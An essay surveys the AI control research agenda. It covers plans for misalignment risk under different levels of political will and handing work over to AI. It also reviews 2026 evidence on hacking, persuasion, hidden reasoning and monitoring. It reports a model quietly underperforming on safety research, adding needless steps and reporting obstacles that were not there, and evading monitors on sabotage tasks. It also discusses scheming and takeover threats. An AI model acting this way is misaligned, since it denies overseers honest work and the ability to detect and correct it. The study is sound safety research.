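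Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, published on Redwood Research's blog in 2025, treats the point at which human researchers become obsolete as a boundary of the plan. A plan that runs out there has not necessarily failed, because people only have to reach that point safely, with AI systems trustworthy enough to replace them. The reply to Wentworth sets the same goal for replacing human safety researchers.

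A safety plan written for a company still assumes that the company wants one. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, January 2025) describes a company that talks about AI risk in general but doesn't take scheming very seriously. Ten of its employees do, but they can't delay a product or demand much computing power, so any safeguard they introduce has to use few resources and cause their colleagues little trouble, or somebody will remove it.

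These ten people could gather evidence of danger, put simple protections in place and do some alignment research. Outsiders could help by preparing research that the ten can easily use. Shlegeris thought it pretty likely that there would be no more political will than this if powerful AI came soon. Control research for this scenario differs from the kind he had imagined in 2023. A mediocre safeguard that takes an afternoon to install could be more useful than an excellent one that slows everybody's work by 10%.

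### From ten years to almost nothing

Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025) arranged these situations by level of political will. Plan A is for a world with strong international cooperation, in which developers have about ten years to invest in safety while AI advances slowly. In Plan B the American government secures one to three years, the same range the founders gave in 2024 for how long leading developers might hold off. In Plan C the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D is for a small team inside a company that otherwise does little. Greenblatt added a Plan E for when almost nobody is making an effort and the best use of time is to increase political will.

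The plans require very different things from control. The entries on control for Plans A, B and E in this table are inferences from the time and resources available.

| Plan | Time for safety work | Who acts | What control is for | How reliance on control ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 10 years | Governments, by international agreement | Keeping AI of roughly human ability safe to use for years | A slow, well-prepared handoff, or a pause that continues |
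| B | 1 to 3 years | The American government | Protecting a concentrated period of safety research | Handoff, or measures to gain more time |
| C | 2 to 9 months | The leading company | Preventing sabotage until the company can trust its AI | A quick and perhaps "janky" handoff |
| D | Very little | A small team in the company | Getting some useful research out of AI with cheap safeguards | A handoff that is plausibly safe, if the team can prepare one |
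| E | None to speak of | Almost nobody | Very little | No planned end |

Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. He still concluded that people should focus on improving the outcome under Plans C and D, because those levels of political will seemed more likely.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the world ends up with Plan D, and that better safeguards that need few resources would cut the risk there by a tenth, from 45% to 40.5%. Total risk would then fall by 1.8 percentage points. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by 38 points, so campaigners would have to raise the chance of that move by nearly five percentage points to achieve the same overall reduction. A later critic took Greenblatt's figures as evidence that political will is the real bottleneck. The figures are consistent with focusing on either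 safeguards or political will, and the choice depends on whether it is easier to improve safeguards or to change what governments will do.

The estimates are tentative, and lead time does not explain all the differences between plans. A world that can agree on Plan A presumably has more competent institutions and more careful companies, which would make it safer even with the same lead time. But the range shows how far Greenblatt had moved from treating the capability window as a property of AI, since the risk from the same model could be 7% or 45% depending on what people did with it.

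### Where the roadmap puts the handoff

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, turns Plan A into a detailed story in which the US and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Its authors, who included Greenblatt, recommended this course but did not predict it. They also published an alignment roadmap, but one of them explained in a discussion of *AI 2040* that it is for Plan C, which allows much less time.

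Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen called the roadmap a very rough draft. They assumed that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead and that its leaders will accept a delay of several months. They thought a takeover by misaligned AI might still be the most likely outcome, and they expected companies to act much less reasonably in practice.

The plan divides the work into four phases. In the first, preparation, which has already begun, AI is too weak to pose a major existential risk by itself. The second begins when AI makes the labour that goes into AI research three times as effective, or can do virtually all of a fairly senior research engineer's job. From then on, scheming is a serious concern, and the company has to control its AI while getting as much safety work out of it as possible. In the third phase, the company stops making its AI more capable and uses most of its lead time for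 safety work. In the fourth, it hands over to AI systems, which do virtually all the work of building their successors, dealing with outside threats and deciding strategy.

The roadmap defines the top of the window more precisely with two capability levels. "Min-H" is the lowest level at which a handoff could work. An AI at this level can automate both AI research and continuing safety research, although the company may still have to align it and improve some narrow skills. "Max-C" is the highest level at which control still works without too much burden. By default, the company should pause at Min-H, because its AI can then give as much help as the company needs before handing over.

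Suppose a handoff becomes possible at 65 on the scale used earlier, where AI becomes transformatively useful at 50 and uncontrollable at 70. If the company's control methods work until 70, it can keep its AI under control up to 65, pause there, and hand over once it has good evidence that the AI is trustworthy. But if control fails at 60, the company has to get from 60 to 65 with AI that it can neither contain nor trust.

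Greenblatt and Larsen considered this possibility. The company could stop at 60, but it would then use up its lead on AI too weak for a handoff. They thought it would probably be better under Plan C to accept some risk of losing control early to gain more time to make the handoff safe. Control began as a safeguard against scheming, but they also discussed deliberately abandoning it before Min-H to save time in a short enough race. This might make sense if scheming seemed unlikely and the resources could do more good elsewhere.

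The company's priorities for what to prevent also follow from the handoff. The roadmap ranks AI secretly tampering with future models as the greatest danger and the sabotage of safety research as the second, both ahead of an AI escaping from the company's computers. An escaped AI would still need a great deal of computing power, whereas one that could shape its successors would benefit from the company's own.

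Handoff is the default exit, but a company has other options. It could let competitors overtake it, put all its resources into safety and share the results with them, though the authors thought its chief executive would be unlikely to agree. It could also use controlled AI to develop emulations of human brains, which could work as fast as AI without being alien to us. The authors guessed, with very low confidence, that developing them would take three to five years of enormous effort, so this option is almost hopeless under Plan C.

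### How much research fits into a lead

The company has to use its lead carefully because time used before the handoff is not available afterwards. If it is six months ahead and pauses for four, it has to do all the research that makes the handoff trustworthy in those four months. Its AI systems will then have two months to align their own successors, stop the competitor or reach an agreement with it.

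In 2024 the founders had illustrated their argument with AI that speeds up safety research 30 times. The roadmap is more cautious. Between the point where AI triples research labour and the point where it multiplies it by 15, Greenblatt expected safety research to speed up only about threefold on average. One of his estimates uses a simple rule:

safety speed-up = (AI research speed-up)^0.6

By this rule, if AI research goes 3 times as fast, safety research goes about 1.9 times as fast, and if AI research goes 15 times as fast, safety research goes about 5.1 times as fast. For safety research to go 30 times as fast, AI research would have to go about 290 times as fast. Safety research speeds up less because people find it harder to judge its quality, a problem that Wentworth and others had raised. Greenblatt expected safety research to fall slightly further behind at higher capability levels,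 though he was very unsure.

With a threefold speed-up, a nine-month lead would yield 27 months of research. The 30 years of research in the founders' example would take ten years, which only Plan A provides. The comparison is a little unfair to Plan C, because the company would spend most of its lead at Min-H, where its AI should be considerably faster, and may not need 30 years of work before a handoff. But there is far less time to spare than there seemed to be in January 2024.

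Others have used similar numbers to argue for handing over to AI systems early. Suppose a competitor will have extremely dangerous AI in three months, and making such AI safe would take people 25 to 125 years, which is 100 to 500 times as long. Supervision slows the work because AI systems have to wait for people to understand what they are doing, so a company that insists on keeping control may run out of time.

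If supervised AI works 30 times as fast as people, it completes seven and a half years of research in the three months, compared with 25 years for unsupervised AI working 100 times as fast. Suppose also that supervised AI doesn't cause a disaster itself, but leaving the work unfinished carries a 50% chance of one. Suppose too that trustworthy AI succeeds after a handoff, while handing over to untrustworthy AI always leads to disaster. An early handoff is then safer as long as the chance that the AI is untrustworthy is below 50%.

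Nobody knows these probabilities, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to choose optimistic ones. The argument also holds only if the competitor can't be stopped. If an agreement could extend three months to three years, supervised AI would finish 90 years of work by the same arithmetic, and there would be little reason to gamble. Greenblatt and Larsen therefore wanted a company to use its AI to gain time as well as to do research, for example by developing ways for governments to check that others are keeping an agreement.

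### Google DeepMind's different measure

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind planned around capability rather than lead time. Their April 2025 approach is for AI at the level of the 99th percentile of skilled adults. It covers misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (those that arise from many people and systems interacting), but concentrates on the first two. To address misalignment, it uses the two lines of defence described earlier.

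DeepMind's approach assumes that progress will be roughly continuous relative to computing power and research effort, which doesn't guarantee that it will be continuous relative to calendar time. Suppose each step up in capability takes a company six months and testing the safeguards for the next step takes two, so the tests finish in time. If the company then uses AI to do its research and each step takes three weeks, progress can be just as continuous relative to computing power and research effort, but the tests take nearly three times as long as each step. A developer that follows DeepMind's approach therefore needs lead time too, because it may have to stop and wait for its safeguards.

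The essay *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* rates the DeepMind approach as the best from any leading AI company but criticises how much has to go right for it to work. It lists eight conditions and argues that the plan fails if any one of them does. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. The conditions are probably correlated, which would make the figure somewhat higher.

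One of the eight conditions can be met in several ways. DeepMind plans to use an early AI to help align later ones, which could work if people can align the early AI, if its misalignment is easy to spot, or if it doesn't need to be aligned. Control is an attempt to make the third of these true. It gives the plan another way to meet this condition, but the plan still fails if any of the other seven conditions doesn't hold.

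A proposal for early AGI systems on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog relies more on repeated attempts. Developers audit a model several times during training. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again. If they keep failing in the same ways, they are supposed to change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment doesn't seem tractable.

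Unlike most plans, such a plan has a clear point at which to give up. It also depends on lead time. If each attempt takes three weeks, a company with a three-month delay gets about four attempts. After the fourth failure, its leaders would have to choose between admitting that alignment had failed and deciding that the latest model looked good enough.

### Does a planned exit answer the objection?

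One objection to capability-indexed research is that its methods are bound to stop working just as AI becomes most dangerous. The roadmap contains a reasonable reply, which is that control doesn't have to work on superintelligence if people intend to hand over to AI before anyone builds superintelligence. The reply succeeds if a handoff becomes possible while control still works, the company has enough time to prepare it, and somebody can tell that the AI deserves to be trusted.

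Whether a handoff becomes possible in time depends on which abilities develop together. AI would have to take over hard conceptual research and strategic judgement, which are the hardest abilities for people to check and for companies to train. Greenblatt and Larsen acknowledged that if AI remains comparatively bad at them, it may be speeding up AI research enormously and be extremely good at hacking by the time it reaches Min-H. Uneven abilities would therefore raise the handoff level towards or past the limit of control.

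Developers could try to lower the capability level needed for a handoff by training AI specifically in conceptual reasoning, for instance by asking it to rediscover known results in physics or unpublished ones in safety research. The plan supports doing this cautiously, because the same training might make AI more capable in general. If it works, control doesn't have to last as long. Developers who researched only control would miss this good use of the capability window.

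Deciding when to trust the AI is harder still. Control can stop a scheming model from sabotaging tests of its aims, and it can protect research on better tests, but the evidence that the model is trustworthy has to come from alignment research. Developers can therefore move beyond control only if alignment research succeeds, even though control was meant as insurance in case it failed. A company that reaches Min-H with excellent safeguards and no progress on alignment has kept itself safe for a while but still has no basis for trusting its AI.

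A longer pause might be the best option. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that under Plan A the world would stop at AI as capable as top human experts, and could stay there indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment. Control would remain useful for as long as the pause lasted. This is close to what Greenblatt called the "non-exit exit" in 2024, and it is the most complete answer to the objection that control will become obsolete, because AI would never outgrow the methods.

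But a pause has to hold everywhere. One reader of *AI 2040* objected that limiting huge data centres wouldn't be enough if researchers kept publishing their ideas, because somebody might find a way to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another thought this unlikely, because about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale or computing power. Another reply said Plan A does include significant attempts to slow progress in algorithms. Somebody else pointed out that if the American and Chinese governments both learned of a very efficient method, each could use it in secret. The AI Futures Project also described a Plan S, in which the world tries to gain much more time, and one of its authors said it might be even better than Plan A.

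An exit plan is most useful for judging a company's behaviour. If a company names in advance the capability at which it will pause, the evidence it needs before handing over control and the people who will decide, outsiders can see when it departs from the plan. Without those commitments, almost any relaxation of control can look like a handoff. Greenblatt and Larsen thought companies would probably make their AI too capable too quickly, keep people nominally in charge out of a misplaced wish to stay involved, and lose the ability to follow what was going on. The AI systems would then be running things without anyone having decided they should.

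## 2026: the capabilities the agenda assumed and the ones that arrived

Every way out of the control period depends on AI being able to do most of the safety research before it can defeat its safeguards. In January 2024 the agenda's founders could only guess whether the abilities would arrive in that order. By the end of 2026 researchers could check that guess against existing systems, notably Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

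### Hacking

Hacking had looked the most likely of the dangerous skills on the founders' list to run ahead of general ability, and it improved very quickly. AISI built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, in which an attacker needs 32 steps to go from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

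AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts in May. It also completed a second network, which had defeated every earlier model, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first network in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the success on the second network. AISI noted that its estimates can change considerably with a later version of the same model. Redwood had wanted companies to repeat their control tests at intervals during training, and this result suggests that they should also repeat them for versions that look like minor updates.

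AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The two models solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, which take an expert up to 12 hours, so AISI could no longer use the set to find their limits.

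These results come from simulated networks that were easy targets, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended network once given access, but could not say how it would do against a well-defended one. In July AISI added that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reported sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and its release caused no catastrophe. That is a fair reply to people who feared the release, but it is less relevant to control, which is mostly about what a model could do inside the company that built it, where it may be writing the company's own code.

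OpenAI went further in September, when it classed Astra as its first model with "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can without human direction find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even against many well-defended targets.

None of this meets the founders' test for a wildly superhuman skill, which is that a human team could not match or explain it even with months to work. Taking over a network falls far short of that if one person could do it in 20 hours. Finding new flaws in well-protected software is much harder, but expert human teams do it too, and they can usually understand such a flaw once someone points it out.

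However, the test sets a very high bar, and control can run into trouble well below it. Redwood Research had granted that the situation is considerably worse when work is merely "quite hard to understand" than when it is easy to follow. The founders had also taken some comfort from companies like Coinbase, which protects huge amounts of cryptocurrency that many people would love to steal. Those defences have held against human attackers, but if OpenAI's description of Astra is right, their record is weaker evidence of how they would hold against AI. The founders' point that an AI may get only one attempt still applies, though.

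### Persuasion

In June 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al.) reported results that are superhuman in any ordinary sense: AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

It is less clear here than with hacking that the AI is wildly superhuman. A team that spent months testing and improving its appeals, as charities do, might match the AI. People can read everything the AI wrote but may still not know why it worked, and the founders' test requires them to explain the result as well as match it.

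A reviewer at an AI company also differs from someone at home deciding whether to give to charity, because the reviewer knows the AI may be hostile and the company can limit what the AI can say to reviewers. But a modest advantage matters if the AI has many chances. Suppose a model can persuade a reviewer to approve something harmful once in every 1,000 attempts, and its failed attempts are never detected. Over 500 attempts, it has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. If its success rate per attempt triples, that chance rises to 78%. The safeguards would then be much weaker, even though a good team could still match the model's skill.

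### How much AI speeds up research

The agenda's founders had pictured AI that makes research about 30 times faster. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, based on ratings by its own models. By then, the company had found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reached a higher figure two months later, after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR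 was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

This is the best published evidence on the subject, but it is still shaky. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a statement that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details might give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

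In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model gave a far higher figure, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

A speed-up of 2 gives a poor result in the founders' calculation. Thirty years of research would take 15 years, plus three months to set up the safeguards. The total would be 10 years and 3 months at the top of METR's range, a speed-up of 3, and more than 23 years at the bottom.

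Even these figures may overstate how much AI speeds up safety research, because METR measured progress in making models more capable, and safety research probably speeds up less. Greenblatt's rule for the alignment roadmap was that doubling the speed of AI research makes safety research only about 1.5 times as fast, so the wait would be about 20 years. But progress depends on computing power as well as labour, so AI may have had to more than double the labour of Anthropic's researchers to double the company's progress. The roadmap's second phase, when scheming becomes a serious concern, begins once AI triples that labour. Anthropic could therefore have been close to needing control while still very far from a 30-fold speed-up.

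The speed-up was small by the standards of the founders' plan but larger than Greenblatt had expected in the short term. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

People also disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds, even though the company had chosen a number in advance and had far better data than any outsider. Its safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In the papers for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but had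 no part in the assessment.

### Whether AI can do the research itself

Most of this speed-up came from people using AI as an assistant. METR saw signs that AI working entirely on its own would soon contribute more, but McCandlish read METR's report as finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) found a similar limit. AI agents were given the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, but they fit Carlsmith's expectation that work with a clear measure of success would be easier for AI to automate than work that somebody has to judge. Safety research includes a good deal of work that somebody has to judge.

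Astra did worse on coding tasks when they were described as safety research, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes to use AI for that research. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that on safety tasks the model added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. The same newsletter's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the safety versions and about 16% on the others. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not show this difference.

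Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treats such tasks as dubious but avoids refusing openly. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by 50%.

Astra's motive for underperforming may not matter much to a company trying to solve alignment in a few months. If the shortfall held across all safety research, the company would get three-eighths less from its AI on safety than on making AI more powerful. In most of these sessions, Astra's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Wentworth had worried about poor research from an AI that was doing its best, while control researchers had worried about deliberate sabotage. Astra's behaviour doesn't fit either description well, though methods for detecting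 sabotage might also catch it.

### Reasoning that people cannot read

Redwood's founders expected hidden thinking to grow beyond GPT-4's few seconds even if nobody changed the basic design, because larger models do more computation for each word.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from June 2026, measured the growth with 43 benchmarks. It had models answer without any chain of thought and compared their success with the time people need for the same tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people just over 3 minutes, according to the summary by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. This task length had doubled roughly every year for six years. The paper's median forecast was that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

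GPT-6 Astra may have reached that point in September. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon without chain of thought between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. AISI had independently estimated 30 minutes, using only mathematics.

The Astra estimate involves a lot of guesswork, because the model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks and few of them contain long tasks. The unadjusted results gave 150 minutes. The researchers thought this was too high, so they added ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered gave 9 minutes, but this excludes the tasks it was best at. The improvement was uneven. Without written reasoning, Astra scored 100% on a causal reasoning test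 where GPT-5.5 had scored 44%, but only 31% on sudoku, up from 25%.

All these figures are far below the three months of hidden thought that the founders were prepared to allow, about 520 hours at 40 hours a week. Reaching that from half an hour would take ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year and 20 months at one every two months.

But the founders were describing projects that a company keeps separate and inspects at the end. A model needs much less hidden thought to consider whether to behave differently when it might be watched. One reader of the Astra post argued that 15 minutes was more than enough for that. Another thought a reasonably competent company could still monitor such a model, since an hour is too short for real long-term planning, but found the trend extremely concerning.

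OpenAI also found that people could miss what the model was doing. Its safety overview says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, and less likely to include anything incriminating there. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that it had mostly seen this behaviour when researchers asked the model for it. The company had no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and it found the model better aligned overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

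Fewer flags suggest better behaviour if the monitors work equally well on both models. If they work less well on Astra, some of the drop could be bad behaviour that they missed. OpenAI had other evidence of better alignment, but the drop in flags is hard to interpret without knowing how much less effective the monitors were on Astra.

Part of the concern was about Astra's design. An ordinary model runs text through its layers once for each new word. Astra repeats some of those layers before it produces the word, according to Kahn (2026) in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*. This can save a lot of computing power, but the extra passes produce no text that people can read. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes Greenblatt as writing that the change "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to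 date".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the reporting was confused. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes his statement that the number of steps Astra can take before it writes anything is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Greenblatt welcomed the disclosure but asked whether OpenAI could easily increase that number later. Pachocki also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker for reasons unrelated to the design. If he is right, a promise to keep the old design would not have prevented this.

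### The gap between the model and its checkers

In early 2024 the founders trusted the leading model, so a developer could use its best AI as a checker. By 2026 that was no longer true. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and Astra scores 167.

The 41-point gap shows that Astra is far more capable than GPT-4, but it doesn't show how often GPT-4 would miss a flaw that Astra had hidden in a program, or whether Astra is good at scheming. A single score averages over strengths and weaknesses, and control depends on a few particular skills in each model. To learn whether GPT-4 can still check Astra's work, somebody would have to repeat Redwood's 2023 experiment with these two models.

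A model's ability to check another AI's work may not improve in step with its general ability. The Astra post includes tests in which a model looks for sabotage in records of another AI's work, with false alarms held to 1.5%. Without writing out its reasoning, Astra caught 54% of the sabotage when it saw only the other AI's actions, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 56%. When it could also read the other AI's chain of thought, it caught 99%, as did GPT-5.5. A checker with time to reason would presumably do better on actions alone. Still, seeing the other AI's reasoning made a much bigger difference here than replacing GPT-5.5 with Astra, a considerably more capable model.

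Developers could probably replace GPT-4 with a newer model that is more capable and still safe to trust, but neither Redwood nor any leading company seems to have published an updated list. *Bruce W. Lee's Shortform* argues that a developer needs to know that a model is good at the specific job and will stay reliable in unfamiliar situations. Lee expects that the weaker models people might be able to trust will remain uneven, so a model could be good at checking code but poor at checking research plans.

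Measurements of hidden reasoning might be a better way to decide which models to trust than asking a model how it would seize power. Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* calls the ability to do hidden reasoning a key risk factor for scheming. A developer could trust only models whose time horizon is below some limit, perhaps one minute. Nobody has shown where the limit should be, and GPT-5.5 might already be too capable to trust by this measure.

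### Gaps between developers

The founders had hoped the leading developers would have 1 to 3 years before others created a large risk. Epoch has estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, lag the best models overall by about 4 months, and that the median stay at the top of its rankings is roughly seven weeks.

The 4-month figure is the closer comparison. If three careful companies keep overtaking one another, each leads only briefly, but the group could still be years ahead of everyone else. Open models are the main reason to doubt that the group has such a lead. Once somebody publishes a model, no agreement among the leading companies can keep it under control.

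Leading companies may be further ahead than public comparisons suggest. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If a company withholds its best model for three months and open models trail released ones by four, its lead over open models is seven months, still well short of a year, or less if open-model developers are also withholding models.

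Three new models in about four months also leave little time for testing each one. And a lead is useful only if the company can keep its models from being stolen, because a theft could erase a lead of any length overnight. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi quotes Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, as saying that if a company built very powerful AI and then delayed using it, there was a good chance that the system would leak or be stolen.

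### Where this put AI in the window

The table compares the forecasts with what had happened by December 2026. The last column gives the confidence that the evidence supports.

| Forecast or hope in 2024 | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful AI would not be wildly superhuman at hacking | It took over small undefended networks, and OpenAI says it can find new flaws in well-protected systems | Still true, but hacking is ahead of independent research | Medium |
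| Useful AI would not be wildly superhuman at persuasion | It beat debate champions and professional canvassers | Probably still true | Low |
| Useful AI would speed up research about 30 times | About 2 times at one company | Not reached | High |
| Hidden reasoning would stay within several months of human thought | Probably 15 to 40 minutes | Still true, but growing faster than forecast | Medium |
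| Trusted models would be good enough to check useful AI | No agreed successor to GPT-4 | Unknown | Low |
| Leading developers would have 1 to 3 years | Open models about 4 months behind | Much too optimistic so far | Medium |

AI had not yet entered the capability window as the founders defined it, because it was not transformatively useful. It may not have been very dangerous in their sense either, which requires the ability to cause an existential catastrophe. But the danger seemed to be arriving first. On the scale used earlier, where AI becomes very dangerous at 40 and transformatively useful at 50, the systems of late 2026 might be somewhere around 40. Shlegeris had said that AI between those two points should stay switched off, but companies were using these systems for much of their work.

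How long AI would take to cross the window was now a practical question. Cotra calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration reinforces itself. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident. Christiano warned in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that AI systems might try to overthrow a government, and even succeed, as early as 2027.

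These forecasts extrapolate from about a year of measurements at a single company, which had hidden much of the evidence, so they could easily be wrong. They agree with the founders' guess that a company in a hurry might cross the window in 6 to 12 months. To finish within 12 months, a company would need a 40-fold speed-up, about 20 times what METR measured at Anthropic. It would have to build AI capable of that speed-up, and keep it under control, within the same year.

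## 2026: control inside AI companies and the incidents that tested it

AI had not reached the capability window by late 2026, but companies were already running systems that could do serious damage, and those companies had begun to adopt control methods. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision) broke into another company's systems. The attack tested control methods while most of the field was still preparing for later AI. It also tested the predictions of the field's founders about what people would do after catching an AI misbehaving.

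### What companies had adopted by April

The second annual ControlConf drew 200 researchers, engineers and policy specialists for two days in April. According to *ControlConf 2026*, the field a year earlier had consisted mostly of scattered papers and blog posts, plus dedicated teams at AISI and Anthropic.

OpenAI reported that it used its leading models to monitor its internal coding agents, and that these monitors could read the agents' chains of thought. The monitors had found several kinds of misbehaviour but no scheming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had gained a mode in which a model decides whether to allow each action, so the user doesn't have to approve every command. Anthropic and Meta had added sabotage evaluations to their system cards, the test reports that companies publish with new models. In these evaluations, testers give an agent an ordinary task and a hidden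 harmful one, then check whether it can do the harmful one without a monitor noticing.

Outsiders had started to check some of these safeguards. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security as a hostile model might. He had substantial access to staff and systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a broader pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from misaligned agents inside their companies.

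OpenAI used a leading model as its monitor, whereas Redwood's original design had a weaker, trusted model check a more capable one. A leading model is better at spotting ordinary misbehaviour. But if the agents were scheming, a monitor of similar ability might be scheming too and not report them. OpenAI's finding of no scheming is therefore reassuring mainly to people who already thought scheming unlikely.

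Several speakers at the conference used the same timeline, taken from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In it, an automated coder arrives by mid-2028, a superintelligent AI researcher by early 2029 and superintelligence by mid-2029. These were 25th-percentile estimates, so each had a one-in-four chance in the model of arriving that soon. Planning around early dates fits Cotton-Barratt's 2015 argument. On this timeline, the field had about two years to prepare before the automated coder arrived, then roughly another year before superintelligence.

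Most keynote speakers thought the bulk of the risk still lay ahead, which left open when control would help most. It might help most at or just before superintelligence, if such a system turned out to seek power and people had to contain it. Or it might help most earlier, when an AI that programs better than any human could hack the data centre it runs in or tamper with its successor. Thomas Larsen argued for the earlier period, saying that the first such models could not take over the world directly but would gain a great deal of leverage from the data centres running them.

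### A field worried about its own relevance

Aryan Bhatt's warning at the conference about losing readable reasoning or moving to continual learning was partly a complaint about short-sightedness. Scheming causes little of the misbehaviour that companies see today, so a team that gets good at catching that misbehaviour may learn little about catching a schemer whose reasoning nobody can read. Bowen Baker of OpenAI added that the ability to monitor reasoning was fragile. His team was publishing tests of how much a monitor can learn from a chain of thought, which would at least show whether that ability was declining.

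Alex Mallen of Redwood Research described "fitness seekers", models that mainly aim to score well on their current task. People could often satisfy such a model easily, so it would be much easier to manage than a schemer. It might still do sloppy work where nobody can check the result, be manipulated, or take over once it was capable enough. Its motives could also change during use, through memory or notes shared with other copies.

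Safeguards that hold against a schemer should mostly hold against a fitness seeker, which is less patient and less organised. But companies would need them in more places. A fitness seeker may cheat wherever it can raise its score, including in training runs and tests that nobody considers dangerous, while a schemer waits for an opportunity worth the risk.

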